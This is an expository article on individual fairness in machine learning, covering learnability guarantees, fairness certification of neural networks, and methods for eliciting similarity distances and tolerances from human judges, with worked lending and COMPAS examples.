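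Group measures of fairness can also look better on the training data than in the population. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) bounds this difference for demographic parity, and one term in the bound is smallest when the sample has equal numbers from both groups. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) requires that neither group's share of the population shrink towards zero and that the predictor not depend too closely on the particular sample.

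### Being accurate as well as fair

A constant predictor is fair to everyone, including people the lender has never seen, so a useful guarantee must also cover accuracy. In the standard framework of probably approximately correct learning, a learner must, with high probability, find a predictor almost as accurate as the best one in a given class. Rothblum and Yona add fairness as a hard requirement and call the result probably approximately correct and fair (PACF) learning. PACF learning makes no assumption about where the labels come from.

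In the strong version, the learner's predictor must satisfy α and β in the population. Its error rate must also come close to that of the best predictor in the class that satisfies slightly stricter limits, α − ε and β − η. With enough data, the lender can make ε and η as small as it likes. In the relaxed version, the predictor must still satisfy α and β, but its error rate is compared only with those of predictors that satisfy some much stricter limits, α′ and β′, and more data do not bring these limits closer to α and β.

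Given enough time, strong learning is always possible for a class with low Rademacher complexity. The learner goes through every predictor in the class, discards those that violate the constraint too often on the sample, and keeps the most accurate of the rest. This takes about as much data as ordinary learning, but the search may take exponential time.

### Linear and logistic predictors

The search is hard because a cap on the number of violations is not convex. Suppose one predictor exceeds the limit for one pair by 0.4 and exactly meets the limit for another, while a second predictor does the reverse. If both predictors give the higher score to the same person in each pair, their average exceeds both limits by 0.2. It therefore has twice as many violations as either predictor, but its total excess is still 0.4. For linear predictors, averaging the weights averages the scores, so the average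 of two predictors that satisfy a cap on total excess also satisfies it. The learner can then find the most accurate predictor under the cap in polynomial time.

To guarantee a violating share of at most β at tolerance α, the learner caps the mean excess at αβ. Rothblum and Yona prove that it then matches the accuracy of every linear predictor whose violating share is at most αβ − α′ at some smaller tolerance α′, up to a small error. With α = 0.1 and β = 2 per cent, the cap is 0.002. The learner then matches predictors that violate the strict condition in at most 0.2 per cent of pairs, and those that violate a tolerance of 0.001 in at most 0.1 per cent. The guarantee is relaxed because the learner need not match a more accurate predictor that only just satisfies the lender's own limits. It still matches the best perfectly fair linear predictor, up to the same small error.

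Linear predictors are also quite restrictive. Rothblum and Yona scale everyone's features to lie within a ball of radius 1 and limit the weights so that scores stay between 0 and 1. A score can then change by at most half the distance between two people's features, which is too gradual for an employer who wants to hire nearly everyone above a certain quality and almost no one below it. Logistic predictors can change more sharply. They have the form

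h(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−4ℓz)),

where z is a weighted sum of x's features and ℓ, which may be at most L, is the slope at the steepest point. At z = 1/ℓ the score is already 0.98, and at z = −1/ℓ it is 0.02.

The S-shaped curve makes even the cap on total excess non-convex. Rothblum and Yona avoid this by learning a linear predictor in a space with infinitely many features, where some linear predictor closely approximates each logistic one. The learned predictor need not be logistic. The sample size and running time are polynomial if L is fixed but exponential in L, and Rothblum and Yona cite earlier work suggesting that their method cannot avoid this kind of growth. With L = 3 and an allowed error of 0.1, the formula in the proof gives a sample size of more than 10^58. A smaller sample might well be enough, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

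### Why perfect fairness can be hard to learn

Even when a perfectly fair and accurate predictor exists, there may be no efficient learner that can find it safely. Rothblum and Yona prove this with a task that would be trivial without the fairness constraint. In a simplified version, each person has n features, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The label is the first feature, so a rule that uses only that feature is always right.

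The distance depends on a public string y of 2n bits. Two people with the same label are at distance 1. For two people with opposite labels, a string of bits records which of the other n − 1 features differ between them. This string is the input to a pseudorandom generator, a public function that stretches a short random string into a longer one that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a truly random one. If the output is y, the two people are at distance 0, and otherwise they are at distance 1.

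There are two ways to choose y. In the first, someone picks a secret short string s and publishes the generator's output. Everyone then has a hidden twin who has the opposite label and differs in exactly the other features that s marks. The twins are at distance 0, so every perfectly fair predictor must give them the same score, and its average error on each pair is 1/2. The whole population consists of such pairs, so its overall error rate is also 1/2.

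In the second, y is truly random. The generator has at most 2^(n−1) outputs among 2^(2n) possible strings, so y is almost certainly not one of them. In that case nobody has a twin, every two people are at distance 1, and the constraint rules out nothing, so the rule based on the first feature is perfectly fair as well as always right.

If an efficient learner given one of these distances did noticeably better than chance without twins but not with them, we could tell from its error rate whether y came from the generator, which no efficient algorithm can determine. So a learner that beats chance without twins must also beat it with twins, where doing so violates the constraint. An efficient learner that never violates the constraint must therefore have an error rate of almost 1/2 in both cases, even though a perfect predictor exists in one of them. The proof assumes that there are one-way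 functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

Approximate fairness removes the difficulty because twins are rare among random pairs. With 100 features, two random people are twins with probability 2^(−100), so the rule based on the first feature passes for practically any β above zero, even when every person in the population has a twin who gets the opposite answer.

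Rothblum and Yona call these distances "arguably contrived", though they obey the triangle inequality. The result rules out an efficient learner that is perfectly fair and competitive in accuracy under every possible distance. It does not show that learning is hard under a distance based on credit scores. Rothblum and Yona leave open whether natural kinds of distance avoid the problem.

The difficulty is combining perfect fairness with accuracy. If the distance is a known metric, a lender can extend fair scores to newcomers by giving each new applicant u the smallest value of h(v) + d(u, v) over all past applicants v, capped at 1. By the triangle inequality, the strict condition then holds for every pair, old or new. For example, after the midpoint repair, A scores 0.225 and B scores 0.325, so a newcomer halfway between them in creditworthiness gets 0.275. But in the cryptographic example,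 even if the lender has scored everyone in its sample correctly, almost every newcomer is at distance 1 from all of them and so gets a score of 1, and half of these scores are wrong.

### Protecting many groups with few distances

Rothblum and Yona assume that the learner can look up the distance between any two people. Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018), in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, assume only that a panel of experts can judge the distance for a random sample of pairs. The judgments may be noisy as long as they are right on average, and the distance may depend on information that the learner never sees, such as a sensitive attribute.

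Their condition, metric multifairness, applies to sets of pairs. The lender or regulator chooses a collection C of such sets, and for every set S in C the predictor must satisfy

average score gap in S ≤ average distance in S + α.

If C contained each pair as its own set, this would be the ordinary pairwise constraint. But a small sample gives no information about most individual pairs, so each set must cover at least a share q of all pairs.

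The protection depends heavily on which sets C contains. Suppose C compares only whole racial groups, and one group has much better credit on average than the other. The average distance between the groups is then large, so a lender could treat unqualified members of the first group better than qualified members of the second and still pass. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend a very large collection of overlapping sets, such as every set that a short decision tree can pick out. Some of these sets may contain mostly similar pairs, even if nobody knows in advance which ones.

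The protection for individual pairs follows from an averaging argument. If the average distance in a set is at most e, then at least a share 1 − p of its pairs meet the constraint at a tolerance of (e + α)/p. If e and α are both 0.01, at least 80 per cent of the pairs meet it at a tolerance of 0.1, and at least 90 per cent at 0.2. In sets with larger distances, pairs with score gaps below their limits can offset pairs that exceed theirs. For example, the three pairs of loan applicants that include B have an average distance of 0.3 and an average score gap of 0.317, so this set passes at a tolerance of 0.02, although A and B are 0.25 over their limit.

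The number of distance judgments grows only with the logarithm of the number of sets. It is about

log(|C|/δ)/(q α²),

leaving out constants and smaller factors. For a million sets that each cover at least 10 per cent of pairs, with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 17,000 judgments. A billion sets would need only about 40 per cent more. If the sets could be as small as 1 per cent of pairs, the million sets would need 170,000. These numbers are tiny compared with the number of pairs in a population, but they would still keep a panel of experts busy for a long time. Kim and colleagues prove that the logarithmic growth is nearly unavoidable. With many fewer random judgments, a learner that satisfies the condition can do hardly better than one that asks for none.

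At each step, their algorithm for linear predictors looks for a set whose average gap is too large. If it finds one, it changes the weights to shrink that gap. Otherwise, it changes them to reduce the prediction loss. At the end, it averages the weights from the steps where it found no such set. Checking a billion sets at every step would be slow. A faster search is possible if an efficient algorithm can find the rule in C that best matches given labels, but that problem is hard in general. Under the same cryptographic assumption as before, no efficient method works for every collection.

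Kim and colleagues also describe a version that corrects existing predictions for a fixed list of people. This version can be more accurate because it can change each prediction separately, but its guarantee covers only the people on the list.

They acknowledge that Rothblum and Yona's condition is stricter, because it protects every group that is large enough, not only the sets in C. A regulator can use the stricter condition if it has a complete distance, such as a credit score, but cannot check it for every large group if it has only a panel's judgments on some pairs.

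### Certifying a network near the data

A regulator may instead want a certificate for one finished model, meaning a proof that no two similar people get outputs further apart than the tolerance. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a method that runs two copies of a neural network side by side, feeds them similar inputs, and uses a solver to check whether the outputs can differ by more than the tolerance.

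A global certificate covers every possible input, which makes it both strict and computationally demanding. Wicker, Piratla and Weller (2023), in *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness*, point out that it must cover even a three-year-old billionaire who applies for a small-business loan. They also report that training a network with only 32 hidden neurons to meet a global standard could take 12 hours on a machine with several graphics processors. A local certificate covers only people similar to one given person, so it may not cover the next applicant.

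Wicker and colleagues propose an intermediate guarantee. A person's worst gap is the largest difference in score between them and anyone within a cutoff distance. The certificate limits the average worst gap, both for the observed data and for any population close to those data in Wasserstein distance, which measures how far people's features would have to move, on average, to turn one population into the other.

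One person's worst gap can be bounded by drawing a box around the person's features that is large enough to contain everyone within the cutoff, then working out the lowest and highest value each neuron can take, layer by layer, up to the output. The difference between the highest and lowest possible outputs is at least as large as the true worst gap. This takes only about as much computation as two ordinary predictions. To allow for changes in the population, the method enlarges the boxes and finds the combination of enlargements that gives the largest average bound.

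They tested this on US census data, using two-layer networks with 256 neurons per layer. The tasks were to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, had a job, or had health insurance. Each cell shows accuracy, followed by the certified limit on the average worst gap.

| Training | Income | Employment | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, without gender as an input | 82.0%, 1.000 | 80.9%, 0.999 | 72.1%, 1.000 |
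| SenSR | 78.2%, 0.995 | 74.3%, 0.639 | 70.9%, 0.899 |
| Penalty on the local bound | 77.1%, 0.130 | 74.3%, 0.178 | 69.9%, 0.288 |
| Penalty on the distributional bound | 72.5%, 0.042 | 72.4%, 0.067 | 68.1%, 0.071 |

A limit of 1 guarantees nothing, since no score gap can be larger. It does not prove that the ordinary networks were unfair, because the boxes overestimate the gaps, especially in large networks. The networks with the strongest certificates lost between 4 and 9.5 percentage points of accuracy. On the income data, penalizing the local bound reduced accuracy by about half as much, but the limit was three times as high.

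The limits are calculated from a sample of 1,000 people. By a lemma in the paper, the population value is within about 0.043 of the sample value with 95 per cent confidence, a margin as large as the smallest limit in the table. The certificate also covers only an average, so some people may have much larger gaps.

Wicker and colleagues also trained networks on Californians and applied them to people in other states. The certified limits were higher than the worst average they found in any other state, but reasonably close to it for networks trained with the distributional penalties. Their slowest method could train a network with 4,096 neurons on a laptop in under an hour, though they note that networks in use may be larger.

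### Certifying a network for every input

Other researchers have kept the global standard but apply it only to people who match on everything except a protected attribute, requiring that they get the same yes-or-no answer. Even with this narrower requirement, the verification tool Fairify certified none of the 25 trained networks its developers tested. It proved 19 unfair and was inconclusive on the other six.

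*FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) instead measures the percentage of possible inputs for which a network is provably fair. The tool of the same name starts with all possible inputs and calculates the range of outputs for, say, men and women separately. If the ranges guarantee the same decision for both, it certifies the whole region as fair. Otherwise, it splits the region and tries again. In an illustration with 30 pairs of job applicants, each pair differing only in gender, the tool first separates high interview scores from low ones and can then certify 12 pairs, or 40 per cent. Splitting the remainder lets it certify another 20 per cent.

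| Dataset | Protected attribute | Networks | Accuracy | Inputs certified as fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | Age | 8 | 88.2–89.6% | 83.7–96.4% |
| German Credit | Age | 5 | 69.3–75.3% | 32.7–99.8% |
| Adult | Gender | 12 | 78.6–85.2% | 19.1–91.1% |
| COMPAS | Race | 7 | 72.0–74.0% | 97.3–98.2% |

FairQuant found at least nine unfairly treated inputs in each of the 32 networks. Analysing the largest, which had 10,000 neurons, took less than two minutes. But the percentage of inputs it certifies as fair gives every possible combination of features equal weight. One German Credit network had more than 435 trillion possible inputs, most of which describe nobody who will ever apply for a loan. A network certified as fair for 98 per cent of inputs could therefore treat more than 2 per cent of real applicants unfairly, or fewer.

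The remaining inputs are not necessarily unfair either, since many of those on Adult and German Credit were undecided. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025), which presents a tool called PyFair, similarly warns that a search that runs out of time without finding an unfair pair has not proved that there is none. A proof also applies to the mathematical description of a network, and rounding errors in the software that runs it can make the network behave differently.

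In *Correct-By-Construction*, Zhang and Sun (2025) try to make verification after training unnecessary. They start with an untrained network that gives nearly the same output to everyone, and use Fairify to prove that it is fair for all inputs. During training, they randomly replace people's protected attributes, with probabilities meant to cancel out the attribute's influence on each update. They compare the results with ordinary training and with Wicker and colleagues' method. Each cell shows the percentage of test predictions that stayed the same when the attribute changed, followed by accuracy.

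| Data and attribute | Ordinary training | Wicker and colleagues | Zhang and Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 96.4%, 83.3% | 99.7%, 83.2% | 100%, 83.2% |
| German Credit, gender | 87.0%, 75.5% | 100%, 70.5% | 100%, 75.0% |
| COMPAS, race | 90.1%, 72.5% | 100%, 55.4% | 100%, 67.8% |
| Law school, gender | 25.6%, 84.4% | 90.4%, 84.0% | 100%, 84.4% |

Wicker and colleagues' method did no better on COMPAS than Zhang and Sun's untrained network, which was right 55.6 per cent of the time. This comparison does not test the method's certificates, because the method aims at a different guarantee.

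Zhang and Sun prove that an update preserves fairness in expectation, treating the network's response to a small update as linear. This is weaker than their conclusion that the trained networks are provably fair for every input, because random variation and small approximation errors could build up over thousands of updates. They ran the verifier on the starting networks but checked the finished ones only on test data.

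A much simpler way to meet this definition of fairness for every input is to leave the protected attribute out of the model. Two people who differ only in that attribute then have identical inputs to the network and must get the same answer, although other features can still stand in for the attribute. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025), which studies models made of many decision trees, describes a broader definition that also covers pairs of people whose other features differ slightly. Deleting the attribute is not enough to satisfy this broader definition, because two people with slightly different incomes may fall on opposite sides of a cut-off.

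## Where do the distance and the tolerance come from?

Every guarantee so far takes the distance as given, and the usual objection to individual fairness is that nobody has one. Dwork and colleagues left the choice of distance to a regulator or a civil rights organisation, but society would first have to agree, for each task, on how different any two people are. In *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*, Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020) wrote that they knew of no widely accepted distance for most machine-learning tasks, and that practitioners had therefore dismissed individual fairness as impractical.

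A regulator who wanted to state the distance between every pair of 1,000 applicants would need 499,500 numbers. Researchers have therefore looked for easier questions to ask people. The table gives examples for the loan applicants.

| Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| How far apart are B and C, from 0 to 1? | 0.2 |
| Is B more like A or more like C? | A |
| Should the lender treat A and B alike? | Yes |
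| Should B do at least as well as A? | Yes |
| Is a gap of 0.35 between A's and B's chances acceptable? | No |

Only the first question asks for a distance. To turn a comparison or a yes-or-no judgment into a distance, a researcher must assume something about how people reach their answers. The last question is about the tolerance.

### An arbiter who mostly compares

Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, imagines an arbiter, a fair-minded person who knows the field and has no explicit biases. The arbiter doesn't have to explain or define similarity. Ilvento expects the arbiter to find it much easier to compare distances than to put numbers on them, so the method uses many comparisons and few numbers.

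The method begins by choosing one person, r, as a representative. The arbiter's comparisons ("is r more like x or y?") sort everyone else by their distance from r. For 1,000 applicants, a standard sorting method needs at most about 9,000 comparisons. The arbiter then states the distance from r to the first and last people in the sorted list. If the two distances differ by more than α, the method splits the list in half and repeats the step on each half. Otherwise, it assigns the lower distance to everyone in that part of the list. With α = 0.1, the arbiter gives at most about 120 numerical answers for 1,000 applicants, and the number of answers grows only logarithmically with the number of people.

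The estimated distance between any two people is then

|d(r, x) − d(r, y)|.

By the triangle inequality, this estimate is never more than the true distance. That is enough for fairness, because a lender that satisfies the constraint with a smaller distance also satisfies it with the true one. Rounding can raise the estimate by at most α, which has the same effect as an additive tolerance.

Underestimates make the constraint stricter than necessary, by an amount that depends on the representative. If A is the representative, all six distances among the loan applicants are correct, because everyone else is on the same side of A. If B is the representative, A is 0.1 away and C is 0.2 away, so the method estimates that A and C are 0.1 apart when they are 0.3 apart. Ilvento therefore uses several representatives and takes the largest estimate for each pair. If either person in a pair is within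 0.05 of a representative, the estimate is at most 0.1 too low, apart from rounding.

There must be only one arbiter, or several who agree on everything, and their judgments must never change or contradict each other. Ilvento also gives a version that allows limited errors in the numbers and lets the arbiter call a comparison too close to decide. Extending the distance to people the arbiter has never seen also requires assuming that a learner can predict from someone's features whether they are within a given distance of a representative. These results are theorems, so they don't show whether any real arbiter would meet the conditions.

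### The Mahalanobis distance

Ilvento assumes no particular formula for the distance. Most other methods do, and the usual choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which combines the differences between two people's features using adjustable weights. Suppose a lender records two features, income and debt, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If two applicants differ by u in income and v in debt, their distance is

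d = √(a·u² + 2b·u·v + c·v²).

The weights a and c set how much each feature matters, and b sets how the two differences interact. For any number of features, the formula is √((x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′)), where the matrix M holds all the weights. M must be positive semidefinite, which means the quantity under the root is never negative.

In an example with three applicants, P has an income of 0.6 and a debt of 0.2, Q has an income of 0.8 and a debt of 0.4, and R has an income of 0.8 and a debt of 0.2.

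| a | b | c | Distance between P and Q | Distance between P and R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.14 |

The weights 1, 0 and 1 give the ordinary straight-line distance. Lowering c to 0.25 makes debt matter less. With the weights in the last row, only the difference between income and debt counts, so P and Q are interchangeable even though they differ on both features.

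With seven features, M contains 28 different numbers, and with 20 features it contains 210. That is far fewer than one number per pair of people, and the formula also applies to people added later. But it assumes that a given difference in a feature matters equally at every level, so a rise in income from 0.1 to 0.2 counts as much as a rise from 0.8 to 0.9 unless someone transforms the feature first.

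### Learning from comparisons with mistakes

In May 2026, Olson and colleagues showed how to learn a Mahalanobis distance from comparisons alone, even if some of the answers are wrong. They ask experts whether person i is more like j or k, and assume that the probability of answering j is

1/(1 + exp(d²(i, j) − d²(i, k))).

This is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons. If the squared distances are 0.5 and 1.5, the expert picks the closer person 73 per cent of the time. If the distances are equal, the expert is equally likely to pick either person.

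The method searches for the matrix M that makes the observed answers most likely. Gradient descent, which improves M in small steps, can fail if it starts from a poor initial M. Olson and colleagues therefore estimate all the pairwise distances from the answers and use them to derive a rough M as the starting point. They prove that after T steps with n people, the error in M is at most a constant times e^(−T) + 1/n. The proof assumes that the answers follow the formula above and that only a few combinations of features matter.

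Olson and colleagues had no human respondents in their experiments. For each dataset, they generated a random "true" M and simulated the answers. For the artificial datasets, which had 120 people, they used half of all possible questions, or about 840,000 answers. At ten seconds each, these would take one person more than 2,300 hours. Fewer answers might be enough, but the theorem also assumes a fixed share of all possible questions, whose number grows with the cube of the number of people. Olson and colleagues call such questions reasonable to ask in the real world, and each one is, but it would not be reasonable to ask this many.

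They then trained classifiers to be fair under the estimated distance and checked them under the true one. Their measure was the model's prediction loss after an adversary swaps each person for a similar one, divided by its loss before the swap. On two artificial and three real datasets, the results under the two distances differed by less than 1 per cent. But every ratio was between 0.996 and 1.007, so the swaps had almost no effect under either distance. A constant predictor would have a ratio of exactly 1, so we can't tell from this test how well the estimated distance would protect people from a model that reacts strongly to their features.

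Error-free comparisons also can't determine the scale of the distances, because the answers would be the same if every distance doubled. The Bradley-Terry model gets the scale from experts' mistakes, because its formula implies that people who answer more consistently see larger differences. A more careful panel would therefore produce larger distances, which would allow a lender to treat people more differently. Consistency has no obvious connection with how large a difference in treatment is fair, so someone would still have to set the scale separately, perhaps with a few numerical answers like those of Ilvento's arbiter.

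### Differences that should not count

Sometimes people can say which differences are irrelevant even if they cannot say how much the relevant ones matter. FACE, a method from Mukherjee and colleagues, uses this knowledge. It starts with a group whose members should all count as alike, so whatever varies within the group must be irrelevant to the task. FACE finds the directions in which the group varies most and gives them a weight of zero. If the members differ from one another as P and Q do, with income and debt rising together, FACE produces the weights 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5.

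The user has to choose how many directions to remove, and the irrelevant variation within the group must be larger than any relevant variation that remains. Mukherjee and colleagues bound the error in M by a sum of terms, one of which does not shrink with more data. If the irrelevant variation is 11 times as large as the rest, this term is 1/(11 − 1) = 0.1. If it is only twice as large, the term is 1, so the bound guarantees nothing, because this kind of error can't exceed 1.

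For messier data they propose EXPLORE, which learns from pairs that people have labelled comparable or not comparable. It assumes that a pair at distance d is labelled "comparable" with probability 2/(1 + exp(d²)), which falls from 100 per cent at distance 0 to 54 per cent at distance 1. EXPLORE handles disagreement better, but it makes less use of a large group whose members really are alike.

Mukherjee and colleagues tried both methods on word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. They treated 1,200 popular baby names from New York City as comparable, reasoning that a CV-screening system, for example, should treat all names alike. They then ran ten standard tests for associations between words. Three tests covered harmless associations, such as flowers with pleasant words, which all remained. The other seven covered associations with race, gender or age. EXPLORE made five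 of these statistically insignificant, and so did FACE when it removed 50 directions. The association between mathematics and male words remained under both methods.

An experiment on Adult, an income dataset, used recorded gender and income instead of human judgments to decide who was comparable. Two people counted as comparable if they were of opposite gender and in the same income class, and as not comparable if their income classes differed. Training with SenSR and the resulting distance raised spouse consistency to 96.6 per cent, compared with 93.4 per cent for SenSR's original distance, and balanced accuracy was half a percentage point higher. But this definition relies on recorded income to determine who is alike. If an employer underpaid women, the distance treats an underpaid woman as comparable with men who earned less because they were less qualified.

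### Equally deserving people

Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations*, object to any similarity measure based on labels, because fairness is supposed to correct inequities that biased labels conceal. They instead ask people to judge which individuals are equally deserving. For example, papers about programming languages tend to attract fewer citations than papers about machine learning, so an experienced recruiter may know that two candidates with very different citation counts are equally strong, even if the recruiter can't write a formula for comparing them.

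Each such judgment links two people in what Lahoti and colleagues call a fairness graph. Their method then computes a new position for each person from that person's features. A weight sets the balance between keeping people with similar data close together and pulling linked people towards each other. Newcomers get a position from their features alone, so nobody has to judge them. Because each new position is a weighted sum of the features, the straight-line distance between two positions is again a Mahalanobis distance.

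They tested this on simulated applications to graduate school. One group's test scores and other supplementary results were inflated by one standard deviation, as private coaching might do, without making its members any more able. A program compared the students in place of human judges. It assessed each group with a separate model and counted two students as alike if their predicted chances of finishing fell in the same band. It compared 5,538 of the 360,000 possible pairs. Using these judgments, the method gave more accurate predictions of who would finish than the original data did, and its error rates were nearly equal in both groups. Fairness and accuracy improved together because the judgments corrected for the inflated scores. The experiment shows how much accurate judgments can help, but it did not test whether people would supply them.

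Human judges will rarely cover more than a small share of the pairs. *FairExpand* (Salganik, Salha-Galvan and colleagues, 2025) tries to fill in the rest for networks, such as the users of a social media site, by alternating between two steps several times. The first step trains a model with a penalty for treating known similar users differently. The second uses another model to predict which other pairs are similar, and adds the most likely ones to the list along with some random pairs. This second model treats unjudged pairs as unknown rather than dissimilar, and the random pairs help it reach parts of the network with no judgments. On six real networks, the method made the results fairer while accuracy remained high.

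There is less reason to protect the added pairs than the original ones. No one has judged the random pairs to be similar. The predicted pairs come from representations that the first step has already pulled together, so an early mistake could carry over into them. If a lender used such a method, an applicant who complained of unequal treatment might learn that the comparison was based on a prediction rather than a person's judgment.

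### Judgments as constraints

Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, do without a distance. They show a stakeholder two people and offer four options: treat them alike, treat the first at least as well as the second, treat the second at least as well as the first, or set no constraint. The answers directly limit the scores. If a stakeholder wants B treated at least as well as A, the limit is

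h(A) − h(B) ≤ α.

A distance can't express that C is more creditworthy than B, because it is the same in both directions. A distance of 0.2 between them would still allow the lender to score C slightly below B. A one-way judgment with a small tolerance would prevent that.

Stakeholders may contradict one another, and their answers don't have to obey the triangle inequality. Jung and colleagues therefore cap the average excess, weighting each excess by the share of stakeholders who asked for that limit. Suppose 80 per cent of a panel want A treated at least as well as B, and the limit α is 0.1. If B leads A by 0.35, the excess is 0.25, which adds 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 to the total. The total is then divided by the number of ordered pairs the panel saw.

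Jung and colleagues prove that anyone who can solve ordinary classification problems efficiently can also solve them with these constraints, and that compliance on a large enough sample carries over to new people. They then collected judgments about COMPAS defendants from 43 people, whose ideas of fairness varied widely, as did the extent to which those ideas conflicted with accurate prediction. Most of the conflict came from a small fraction of the constraints, so a regulator might be able to review individually the ones that reduce accuracy most. Auditors can also supply this kind of judgment by reacting to a system's decisions as it makes them.

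### What people said about COMPAS defendants

Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, recruited 29 Americans who said they had served on a jury, and kept the answers of the 20 who passed quality checks. Each participant assessed the same 200 defendants, which took about 71 minutes on average. For each defendant, they rated the likelihood of another crime within two years on a five-point scale, decided whether to grant bail and said how confident they were in that decision.

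None of these questions is about similarity, so Wang and colleagues assume that the ratings reflect an underlying distance and that defendants with similar ratings are therefore close together. They used three methods to learn Mahalanobis distances from 140 of the defendants and tested the results on the other 60. The learned distances were only slightly better than straight-line distance at predicting a defendant's rating from those of the nearest neighbours, but clearly better at predicting which of two defendants had a rating closer to a third defendant's.

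In a separate test on the COMPAS tool's own risk scores, the error rate on such comparisons was 29 to 38 per cent with the best learned distance and 31 to 40 per cent with straight-line distance. The differences of 2 to 5 percentage points are similar in size to the variation between repeated runs, though Wang and colleagues describe them as a large margin.

The bail decisions suggest that a rating of risk leaves out part of what people think is fair. On average, respondents granted bail to 18.9 per cent of the defendants they considered extremely likely to reoffend. One respondent granted it to 76.5 per cent of such defendants, and others to none. People can therefore agree about someone's risk and still disagree about how to treat them. The payment scheme also rewarded prediction, since respondents gained ten cents for each bail decision that matched whether the defendant had reoffended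 and lost ten cents for each one that didn't.

In work published in November 2026, Shah asked people about fairness directly. In the first study, annotators judged whether a risk assessment system should treat two defendants similarly. Ten annotators judged 500 pairs of Black defendants and ten judged 500 pairs of white defendants, though the same ten may have judged both. The profiles showed age, sex, current charge and criminal history. They left out race, but the task's heading named the defendants' group. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for complete agreement, was 0.55 for the pairs of Black defendants and 0.51 for the pairs of white defendants. Shah then fitted a Mahalanobis distance to the majority's answers for each group. A distance of 1 is the point at which "similar" and "not similar" are equally likely answers.

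### How large a gap is acceptable?

Shah's second study is about the tolerance. Thirty Black and thirty white respondents each judged 200 pairs of defendants, which gave 12,000 answers. They saw both profiles, both risk scores and the gap between the scores. They were told that the community's standard already counted the two defendants as similarly situated, and were asked whether the gap was acceptable.

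Shah summarised each respondent's answers in two ways. The 50 per cent point is the gap that, according to a fitted curve, the respondent is as likely to accept as to reject. The grid cutoff is stricter and rises in steps of 0.01 for as long as the respondent accepted at least 90 per cent of the gaps below it.

| Panel | Median 50 per cent point | Median grid cutoff | Middle half of grid cutoffs | Gaps accepted | Fleiss' kappa |
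|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black respondents | 0.039 | 0.035 | 0.020 to 0.100 | 42% | 0.40 |
| White respondents | 0.063 | 0.060 | 0.035 to 0.178 | 50% | 0.43 |

Agreement was moderate and somewhat lower than for similarity. White respondents appear to have been more tolerant, but Shah's interval for the difference in median grid cutoffs runs from −0.035 to 0.075, which includes zero. Each panel also judged only defendants of its own race, so even a clear difference could have come from the defendants rather than the respondents.

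Cutoffs varied much more within each panel than between the panels. Among white respondents, the middle half of the grid cutoffs ran from 0.035 to 0.178, a fivefold range. A single tolerance for a whole panel would therefore conflict with the judgements of many of its members. If it were set at the median 50 per cent point, about half of the panel would reject a gap of that size more often than they would accept it. Shah used 0.039 and 0.063 as fixed values to train and test models on COMPAS, not as a settled view of what either community wants.

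### What an unsettled standard costs

A lender may have to change its scores before people have agreed on a standard. Shah measures the disadvantage of doing so using the chain of five people whose scores are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and a tolerance of 0.05. Suppose there are two candidate standards. One protects the first and second people as a pair, and the third and fourth as another. The other protects the second and third, and the fourth and fifth.

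| Standard | Scores after repair | Largest change |
|---|---|---|
| Protects 1–2 and 3–4 | 0.10, 0.15, 0.60, 0.65, 1.00 | 0.1 |
| Protects 2–3 and 4–5 | 0.00, 0.35, 0.40, 0.85, 0.90 | 0.1 |
| Both at once | 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 | 0.4 |

If the lender knows which standard applies, no score has to move by more than 0.1. If it doesn't know and has to satisfy both, some score must move by 0.4, and the scores lose almost all their information. The two standards together link all five people into a chain, although neither does so alone.

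Shah proves that with n people, satisfying every candidate can require up to n − 1 times as much movement as satisfying the most demanding single candidate. This example, with five people, reaches the maximum factor of 4. A positive tolerance also limits the factor. At a tolerance of 0.05, it can't exceed 19, however many people there are.

In this example, a few questions remove most of the avoidable change to people's scores. Shah builds the chain so that all the pairs protected by the same standard are equally far apart. Repeated judgments about the first and second people, and about the second and third, are therefore enough to identify the standard, and the same number of judgments would be enough for a longer chain. A lender that knew the protected pairs but not the tolerance could give both people in each pair the same score, which changes nobody's score by more than 0.125. Learning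 the exact tolerance would reduce the largest change only to 0.1. For longer chains of this kind, the number of tolerance judgments needed to get close to the minimum change grows with the square of the number of people, because the gaps between neighbours become very small.

The disagreement between Shah's panels would have a small effect by comparison. If a lender used a tolerance of 0.039 instead of 0.063 for an isolated pair whose score gap exceeds both, each score would have to move by only 0.012 more. Along a chain the extra movement adds up, reaching 0.12 for ten links. An agency that can afford only a limited number of questions would probably do better to ask first who is similar to whom.

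### A standard of fairness or a record of bias?

Those who rely on human judgment argue that people can recognise unfairness without being able to define it. Ilvento takes this view, which is why the arbiter only has to answer questions. Jung and colleagues add that researchers are unlikely to be the best people to define fairness on their own, and that many philosophers hold that the people a decision affects, and experts who know its context, judge it best. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that people agree about fairness more than they disagree in many areas, so a learned distance can at least correct the biases that everyone recognises.

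The opposing argument is that people's judgments contain the biases the constraint is meant to remove. Lahoti and colleagues warn that widespread bias may mislead even well-meaning judges when they compare people from different groups. Asking more people averages out individual quirks, but not a prejudice that most of them share. Agreement at a kappa of 0.55 could come equally from a shared standard or a shared prejudice. Ilvento avoids the problem by assuming an arbiter without explicit biases, which leaves open how to find one.

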